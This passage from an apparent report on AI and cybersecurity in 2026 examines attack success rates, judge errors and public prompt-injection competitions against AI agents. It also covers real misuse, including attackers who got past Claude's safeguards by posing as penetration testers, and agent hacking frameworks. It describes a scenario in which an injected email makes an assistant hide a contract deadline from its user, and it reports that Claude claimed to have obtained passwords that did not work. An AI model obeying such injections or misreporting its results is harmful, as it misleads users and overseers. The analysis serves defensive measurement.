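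Agents can also set up the tests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain English, then chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers. The paper reports that this cuts the time operators spend writing and rebuilding test code from weeks to hours. A team that already has working scripts would save less. People still have to decide which findings matter and get them fixed.

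All three authors work at Dreadnode, the company that built the agent and runs Crucible. In their case study, the agent used no human-written code and achieved a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2025. This result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform against a current frontier model.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

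The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. Many researchers instead report the share of goals that at least one attempt achieved, which can be far higher, like a benchmark's best-of-three score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

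| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparisons of attack success rates can mislead. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established method. But they generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and picked the most promising one, while they generated only one response with the established method. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

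Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output more random. They got at least one success on 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least do better than repeated sampling.

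The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. Real attempts depart from this in several ways:

- **Some goals are much harder than others.** Imagine 100 requests that each work 1% of the time, and another 100 of which one always works and the rest never do. Both sets have an average success rate of 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker would expect to succeed on about 63 of the first set but only one of the second.
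- **Attempts resemble each other.** A filter that catches one email will probably catch ten rewordings of it.
- **Defenders respond.** A provider may ban the account after the twentieth suspicious request.
- **Attackers learn.** If each failure helps the attacker write a better input, the chance of success rises, and the formula gives too low an answer.

A success rate also depends heavily on the method of attack, so different rates in separate reports don't necessarily mean that the models differ. Jung and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 with three automated methods that each generated 250 scenarios. The model caused harm in 6.0% of scenarios from one method, 12.4% from another and 31.6% from the researchers' own.

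The requests used to test a model may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Answering the harmless prompts still worsens a model's safety score.

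### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the measured success rate when real successes are rare. Suppose 2% of a team's 1,000 attempts truly succeed, and its judge catches 90% of the real successes but wrongly flags 3% of the failures as successes.

| | Attempts | Judge reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 18 |
| Real failures | 980 | about 29 |
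| Total | 1,000 | about 47 |

The team would report a success rate of 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and only 18 of the 47 reported successes would be real. If the developer fixed every weakness, the judge would still mark about 30 of the next 1,000 attempts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

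A team that knows both of the judge's error rates can solve this for the true rate. In the example, (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) gives 2%. But when successes are rare, the result is sensitive to small errors in these rates. If the team believed the judge wrongly flagged 2% of failures when it actually flagged 3%, it would calculate a true rate of 3.1%.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successes on one system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite researchers who found that two judges often mistook a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

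People can check the flagged cases by hand when there are few enough. Jung and colleagues inspected all 192 runs that their judges had labelled harmful and found no sign that the attacking agent had gamed the judges. Checking flagged cases removes false alarms, but to find successes that the judges missed, someone also has to read a sample of the apparent failures. In the example above, the 953 attempts that the judge didn't flag would contain only two real successes, so a small sample would probably miss both.

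### Public prompt-injection competitions

Tests of prompt injection against agents can often avoid some of these judging problems because a program can check whether the agent took a particular action. Large public competitions have tested many models this way. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) ran one with AISI that drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000 of the attempts (3.4%) succeeded.

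A second competition, in late 2025, required attackers to conceal what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models, with 8,648 successes. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

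In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the final response hid the action. Attacks succeeded against every model tested, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but they broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. If they had divided their roughly 12,000 attempts evenly among the scenarios and every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the formula predicts that they would have broken about 80% of scenarios. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, or received far fewer attempts. A company choosing a model for its email assistant would therefore learn more from results on similar email tasks than from the overall rate.

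Attackers in the competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which gave them an advantage over real outsiders, who would have to guess how the assistant works. But participants could not build up an attack over several turns, and most models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the attack success rates may not match those of the same models in normal use.

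Gray Swan repeated the competition several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week bug bounty, a contest with prizes for finding flaws, in which participants attack models inside the scaffolds that customers use. Testing models this way should give a better idea of how well a finished product resists attacks.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

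Researchers can replay a collection of successful attacks against each new model. This takes little effort, and every model faces the same test. But the collection contains only attacks that worked on earlier targets, and a developer can train a new model to resist them.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. None of the attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who used only those attacks would have given Claude Opus 4.5 a perfect score, although participants had found other ways to break it. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A collection is therefore a more demanding test if it consists of attacks that broke the strongest models.

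CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep evolving because real attackers also change their approach when a defence stops them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attack success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%.

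By autumn 2026, the competition's attacks had become a weak test too. Fewer than 1% worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker from 16 agents in eight teams. The agents could see the best attacks so far and leave notes for each other. Each could query the target 20 times per scenario, or 320 times in total across all the agents.

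In their 100 scenarios, the attackers had to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one example, an agent booking a tutoring session would record someone's blood pressure instead. The scoring program gave partial credit for calling the right tool with the wrong details, so the attackers could tell when they were getting closer.

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by weaker Gemini models, which had up to 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after all 320. If attacks had kept succeeding at the average rate of the first 150 queries, the copy would have resisted in about 74% of scenarios after 320. The observed 66% is consistent with attackers learning as they go, but 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

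These results don't mean an outsider could hijack Google's products a third of the time, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the model and gave their attacker a score after every attempt, which a real attacker would not get. They also chose mostly harmless actions, which a model may be less likely to refuse than sending a contract to a stranger. In a separate test on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2.

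Detailed feedback can also help the red team. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) scored each attack by how far the agent got towards the harmful goal. In a simulated workplace chat system, their method had a success rate of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the strongest earlier automatic method. Their main target was a small open model, so the gain might differ on a frontier model.

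Developers can use adaptive attackers to strengthen a model as well as to test it. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model trains against a defending one, and the defender learns to resist what the attacker finds. A developer should then use a different attacker to test the defender, which may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack used in training.

Practitioners can also measure security by estimating what a successful attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models and get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A better attack could quickly lower such estimates.

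## What attackers are seen doing with AI

Evidence of which attacks criminals and spies actually carry out comes from AI developers, who examine accounts on their own services; security firms, which study intrusions and malware; and government agencies, which combine victims' reports with secret intelligence. Red teamers and benchmark designers can't provide this evidence because they choose their own targets. For most of 2026, the evidence from real attacks showed much less change than the tests did. But in November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

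### How investigators observe misuse

An AI developer may notice suspicious activity on its service, such as requests arriving faster than a person could type them. Its investigators can read the requests, look for related accounts, ban them and warn any victims they identify. The conversations show what the AI did more directly than any other source, but they can mislead investigators because attackers can lie to the model about who they are, and the model can wrongly report that an attack worked.

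Security firms start with the victim, looking for traces of the attack such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server the attackers used. They share these traces, called indicators of compromise, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. The traces rarely show whether the attackers used AI, since malware written with AI seldom looks different.

AI use is easier to recognise in malware that contacts a model while it runs than in malware written with AI help, because analysts can find the code that contacts the model. They will therefore probably notice the first use more often, even if it is much rarer. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* describes a Google report from late 2025 on malware that prompts a model to write malicious functions or help it avoid detection.

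Agencies such as the NCSC see evidence from many organisations and can add intelligence about the attackers. Outsiders cannot check the secret part of that evidence, and the rest depends on victims noticing attacks and choosing to report them.

Open-weight models that attackers run privately are the largest blind spot for all of these investigators. Criminals also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, which puts a middleman between the developer and the person giving the instructions.

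Attackers sometimes reveal how they use AI by carelessly leaving their tools exposed online. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) covers an AI hacking tool that operators control through a web console. Researchers had found more than 1,600 of these consoles exposed to the internet by early November 2026. Investigators learned which models attackers preferred by examining consoles that attackers controlled. The sample leaves out attackers who hid their consoles properly, and some of the 1,600 may belong to legitimate testers.

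### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case from a developer's own records. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

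The attackers connected Claude to ordinary penetration-testing tools, which security professionals use for authorised attacks. They told the model they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack.

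Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures Claude's share of the activity, not of the skill. If a model runs thousands of scans while a person makes five decisions, the model has done nearly all the activity, but the operation might still fail without those decisions. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

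Security researchers criticized the report as soon as it came out. Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise and that its techniques were "off-the-shelf things" that existing tools could detect, CyberScoop reported. The Stack quoted a consultant who rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

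The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that the missing indicators could have helped other organisations attacked with the same tools or from the same computers work out that they were also victims. Government agencies had recently published such details about other Chinese espionage. Without them, outsiders had to trust an AI company's account of what its own model had done, although the company benefits when people think its models are powerful.

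The use of off-the-shelf techniques is a weaker reason to dismiss the case, because Anthropic's main finding was that a model could connect familiar techniques into a long operation with little supervision. Other organisations have since observed attackers doing this with different models, which makes Anthropic's account more credible but does not confirm the 80 to 90% figure.

OpenAI had similarly reported in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new abilities from its models. Anthropic has continued to publish misuse reports, most recently *Countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and reports about it, tags that report with 37 of Anthropic's labels for attacker groups and the espionage report with one. The espionage report covers a single case and the later one covers many, so the difference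 in tags does not measure growth in misuse.

### Attack software built on agents

GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffold, but by the summer of 2026 attackers could download one. The NCSC calls such software an "agentic offensive framework". *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a way for a model to use ordinary security tools against a target.

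The most prominent framework is ARTEX. Its developer put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorised testing. The FBI says it was being misused by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

ARTEX has no model of its own. Users can connect it to Claude or GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These were cheap and capable, and they showed no guardrails when attackers described the work as penetration testing.

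The FBI links ARTEX to thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

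Microsoft published three accounts of ARTEX in November. *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using it to search GitHub for secrets that programs use to log in to cloud services. Agents then used the compromised programs to act inside the victims' systems. People have left passwords in published code for years, but an agent can search far more of it. A day later, *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that a criminal group Microsoft calls Storm-3358 had begun using the framework against financial organisations in October.

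Skilled groups also use ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six, including two with Typhoon codenames, the company's label for Chinese state groups, and two with Sleet codenames, its label for North Korean ones. Microsoft found that they used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as mapping networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

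The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, gave the broadest account. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving these frameworks since September. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold for further work by agents or people. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC also named five other frameworks and expected particular tools to "come and go".

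The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, including passwords accidentally published with code, default passwords, services that required no login and badly configured systems. Their tools also offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. But the agents made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An agent can try every password and entry point it finds, learn from the error messages and go from discovering a weakness to exploiting it within minutes.

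The NCSC found this activity noisy and easy to detect, because the frameworks generate a lot of traffic and interact with almost anything they come across. The FBI agrees that the attacks are noisy but warns that they leave little time to respond.

The known cases probably make agents look noisier than they are on average. If a quieter framework were already in use, investigators would be less likely to connect its attacks with AI. The NCSC cautions that future frameworks may be designed to be stealthier.

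"Marked rise" is a description, not a count, and it refers only to AI-assisted attacks. If a criminal who used to scan for weak passwords by hand now uses ARTEX, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises by one but the total number of attacks stays the same. Investigators also got better at recognising ARTEX once others had described it. Neither effect is likely to explain the whole change, since the FBI, Microsoft and the NCSC all describe new victims and faster attacks, but both make its size uncertain.

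### How the NCSC forecasts the threat

Companies planning a year or two ahead also need a forecast of what attackers will do next. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects current trends to 2028. The NCSC's assessment team combined classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The team also takes advice from experts in government, industry and allied countries.

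The team expresses its judgements in fixed terms from a probability yardstick. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for intelligence analysts across the UK government, maintains the yardstick and assigns each term a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
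| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

A "realistic possibility" therefore has a slightly less than even chance of happening, which few readers would guess from the phrase. If the NCSC's estimates are good, about eight or nine of every ten events it calls "highly likely" should happen, so one that doesn't happen would not discredit its method.

*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay.) The NCSC thinks it equally likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June the NCSC's chief executive, Richard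 Horne, previewed a less confident judgement, that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

A single attack would fulfil the ransomware forecast, even though it sounds the most alarming. A hospital or a power company therefore can't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect. The forecast could also be hard to check, because investigators may be unable to tell whether a model helped write the malware.

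In the first of its two earlier assessments of AI, published in January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected more sophisticated uses to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and resources.

The judgement about existing methods has held up well, and even the attacks of autumn 2026 fit it. The judgement about sophisticated uses also looks right for its period, since a state-sponsored group ran the most advanced campaign Anthropic reported in 2025. By late 2026 that restriction had weakened, and the FBI now says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations.

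The judgement about volume is harder to check. The NCSC rated 89 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, which fits the forecast. But the count fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, according to Constantin. These figures cover only the most serious incidents and include attacks that had nothing to do with AI, and no one knows how many there would have been without AI.

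In its second assessment, published in May 2025 and covering the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and attacks more frequent and intense. It also thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed. ARTEX casts doubt on this forecast, because the FBI says it needs little human involvement once somebody has set the objective. But ARTEX attacks mostly exploit simple mistakes, so they may not count as "advanced". Even if they do, the NCSC was not necessarily wrong, because "unlikely" allows a probability of 25 to 35%.

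ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software, wrote that many of the 2024 predictions had come true. That is fair, but several were so broad that they were unlikely to be wrong. The predictions were most useful for ruling out entirely new kinds of attack. A security team that believed the NCSC in 2024 would have spent its money on faster patching and better logins instead of preparing for such attacks, and that would still have been the right choice in November 2026.

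### Why attacks rose months after the tests

The order of events in 2026 helps to separate possible reasons for the delay between test results and real attacks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which performs far above earlier trends in hacking tests |
| 22 June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI will soon transform cyber attack and defence |
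| July | A developer releases ARTEX |
| August | Attackers are using ARTEX by this month at the latest |
| 22 September | Press reports still describe no rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software repairs |
| 3 November | The NCSC publishes its annual review and warns of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |

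In a joint statement, agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) said that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, and gave their timeline as "not years, it is months". The Five Eyes seldom issue joint statements of this kind, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

Three months later, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found vulnerabilities.

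The early November statement can be true even though the NCSC reported three weeks later that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The statement compares attacks with the many newly found vulnerabilities, while the agents in the later report mostly exploited exposed passwords and other old mistakes. Incidents also take time to report and investigate, so a rise that began in September might not have been clear when the annual review was written.

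Adoption delay best explains the timing, because most criminals can do little with a capable model until somebody packages it with tools and instructions. ARTEX provided such a package in July, attackers were using it by August, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. According to Faisal, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike similarly warned that a sophisticated harness can turn an easily available model such as DeepSeek into a powerful hacking tool.

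Attackers were mostly using cheap models, not ones like Mythos Preview, so the autumn's attacks were probably not a delayed effect of the jump that evaluators measured in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, only became available to download in November, after the rise in attacks had begun. Attackers could now connect it to the frameworks they already have, without waiting for new tools to be built around it.

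Safeguards may have helped keep criminals from using the strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and attackers' preference for models that did not refuse suggests that refusals hindered them. But DeepSeek's models are also cheap, which the FBI lists among the reasons for choosing them, so the preference doesn't show how much the safeguards achieved. The 2025 campaign shows that safeguards can fail when attackers lie about their purpose. Some criminals also get around account checks by using illegal resellers.

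Poor detection is a weaker explanation for the quiet summer. Investigators often can't tell that an attacker used AI, but victims still notice locked files and stolen money. If AI had caused a wave of destructive attacks that nobody recognised as AI-assisted, the total number of serious incidents should have gone up, but the NCSC's count went down. Victims of espionage, however, may take months to discover it or never discover it, so a rise in AI-assisted spying could have begun well before September.

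The lack of defenders in tests explains part of the gap between test scores and real damage. AISI's ranges, including Zero Energy, had no security team responding to alerts, whereas in some real ARTEX intrusions, endpoint protection blocked the agents' attempts to reach the servers that control the Windows network. But the lack of defenders in tests cannot explain why attacks increased in September, since real defences did not suddenly worsen.

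The tests also measure skills that most attackers don't need. An attacker has little need to exploit a browser engine when a company has left an administrator's password in its public code. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review began in one of four ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote-access service. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

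A security team therefore can't use a jump in benchmark scores to predict the month when attacks will rise. A better warning sign is the release of a free tool that makes an existing model easy to use for hacking. ARTEX, one such tool, gained an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars within ten weeks, so anyone watching GitHub could see that it was popular.

### Whether AI favours attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026) begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

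Attackers can usually tell whether an attempt worked, because an exploit either runs or fails and malware either contacts its operator or doesn't. An AI agent can use this clear feedback to correct itself and try again. Defenders often lack such feedback, because a week without a break-in may mean either that a new firewall rule worked or that nobody tried to break in.

Attackers also often lose little when an attempt fails, but defenders work on live systems that a company depends on. A repair can take down remote access for the whole staff, and a new firewall rule can stop customers' payments. Chismon points out that some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same.

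Suppose an attacking agent makes 200 attempts a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The agent has about an 18% chance of getting in each day (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), and its failures hardly matter. A defending agent that makes 200 changes a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, has the same 18% chance of disrupting the business. An attacker would accept those odds, but the defender's manager would probably switch the agent off within a week.

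For this reason, Chismon says, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. He still suggests that they use AI, starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. They can then judge further automation by its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and how easily someone can reverse it. These criteria would easily allow an agent to temporarily block one unfamiliar login to the email assistant, but not to rewrite the whole company's access rules.

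In its annual review, the NCSC expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage". They own the systems, so they can add monitoring, change how those systems work and decide what counts as normal behaviour. An attacking agent has to explore a network it has never seen, and the noise it makes gives a prepared team a chance to catch it.

Finding flaws is also part of defence, and it does have a clear signal, because a program that crashes on a test input has a bug whether an attacker or a defender supplied the input. The UK government planned a four-week pilot, Project DROMOS, to look for weaknesses in its own networks with frontier models, then extended it after it proved useful. According to Martin, it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. Chismon's argument applies much more to the next step, installing the fix without breaking anything.

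Britain is also spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Futurescot reports that in the NCSC's longer-term vision, "red" agents would search for weaknesses and "blue" agents would contain breaches as they happen. Most of this does not exist yet, and Chismon says that making autonomous defence safe enough to use is an unsolved problem.

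Chismon's argument is compatible with the NCSC's annual review because he is describing the present, when attackers can use agents freely and defenders can't. The review describes an advantage that defenders could have, and warns that it "is not a given" without investment and clear direction. The autumn's attacks support Chismon's view of the short term, because attackers adopted a new framework within weeks.

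They also show that defenders could gain a lot without any AI. The NCSC said that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The four-hundred-person company with the email assistant could remove passwords from its code and require proper logins on every service before it buys a defensive agent. Many organisations have known about such weaknesses for years and left them alone because attackers seldom found them, but an agent that tries everything will find them.

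## Vulnerability counts and incident reports

The agents behind the autumn attacks mostly exploited local mistakes, such as exposed passwords, which no public register counts. A public register lists flaws in software products, and several databases collect AI incidents. Security teams use both to follow trends, but the number of entries also depends on how hard people search and how much they report.

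### CVE numbers and the list of exploited flaws

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the register of software flaws. MITRE runs it with US government funding. Software makers, security firms and other approved organisations assign each flaw a number, such as CVE-2026-1731, so that a software maker, an investigator and a customer can be sure they mean the same flaw. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details to many entries, such as a severity score from 0 to 10.

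A severity score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Many teams check the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a much shorter list that CISA maintains, to find that out. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and users can do something about it. Attackers may still be using a flaw that isn't on the list, because CISA can add it only after somebody notices an attack and works out how the attacker got in.

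CVE numbers are given to flaws in products, such as a flaw in the software behind an email assistant. They don't cover how one company sets a product up, so letting the assistant open too many folders would not get a number.

### The 2026 figures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026).

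FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, predicted 66,000 CVEs for all of 2026, but the count passed that number in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Late that month, CISA put the total at more than 67,000, and experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If the September and November totals are comparable, about 33,000 CVEs were added in roughly eight weeks, compared with fewer than 20,000 at August's pace.

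Richard Horne of the NCSC said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, Martin reported. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. The kernel's developers have assigned their own CVE numbers since 2024 and give one to almost any fix that might affect security, so their total includes many flaws that an attacker would struggle to exploit.

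A few organisations can also move the overall count. Many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of suppliers, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the numbers down by reporting organisation, which helps show whether a jump comes from the whole industry or from a single organisation.

### How many flaws AI found

CVE records don't give a reliable count of flaws found by AI. Naming the finder is optional, and a credit often names a person or company instead of the tool they used. For example, Willison (2026) points to release notes for a product from the software company JFrog that credit eight CVEs to OpenAI. OpenAI has said that its models found flaws in this product, but the credits don't mention the models.

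Some individual cases are clearer. A Hacktron AI agent found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, without human direction. In October, companies rushed to patch critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) describes how researchers in an OpenAI initiative called Patch the Planet helped uncover the flaws, which had gone undetected for more than ten years. People and models shared that work, so even a careful count of AI-discovered flaws would depend on how much of the work AI had to do for a flaw to qualify.

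Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that Google found flaws discovered by AI were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network. This may reflect the people using AI as much as the models. A researcher paying for long runs would probably aim them at important software and report the most serious results first.

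### Why a higher count can mean more searching

If a program has 500 undiscovered flaws, and researchers find 25 in the first year and then use AI to find 100 in the second, the yearly count quadruples. But the program is no more dangerous at the start of the second year than at the start of the first, and it becomes safer once users install the fixes. The PHP flaws put websites at risk for a decade without being counted.

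Users who don't install the fixes may be worse off, because a published fix shows attackers where to look. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models more to build exploits for known flaws quickly, by comparing old and new versions of a program, than to discover new flaws. The NCSC has found that even state-linked attackers often exploit flaws for which a patch has long been available.

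The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit is more informative than the count. Google recorded 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's increase as almost 100%, perhaps because the two figures compare different months. If disclosures rose steadily between January and August, they totaled about 63,000, and attackers exploited roughly one in 450.

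Exploitation has therefore grown too, and more searching by researchers can't be the whole explanation. But the figure of 141 counts each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. This is one reason Google could report a clear rise in September while British officials said in November that exploitation had not risen in line with discoveries.

Another useful ratio is how often separate searches turn up the same flaws. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a program, a second team finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all the flaws there are:

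estimated total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The teams have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain to be found. If they had only five flaws in common, the estimated total would be 600, with 495 still to find. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams using the same model would tend to find the same easy flaws, so the estimate would be too low.

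### Time-to-exploit

Time-to-exploit is the number of days between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack. Defenders have no time to install a fix for a zero-day, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available.

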